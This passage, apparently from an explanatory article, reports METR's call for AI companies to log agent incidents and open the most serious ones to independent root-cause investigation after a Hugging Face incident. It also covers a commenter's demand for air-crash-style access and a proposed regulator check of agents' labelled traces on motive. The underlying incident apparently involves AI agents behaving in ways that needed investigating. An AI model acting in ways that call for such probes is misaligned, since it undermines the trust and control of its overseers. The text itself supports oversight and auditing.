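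According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the company's investigation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI's terms as too restrictive. The commenter called for the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have, and for laws requiring it after serious incidents if companies don't offer it.

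With such access, a regulator could test the finding about motive. Its experts could pick 50 of the 100 labelled traces at random, label them without seeing the AI agents' labels, and compare the two sets. If each trace took five to seven hours, this would be about two months' work for one person.
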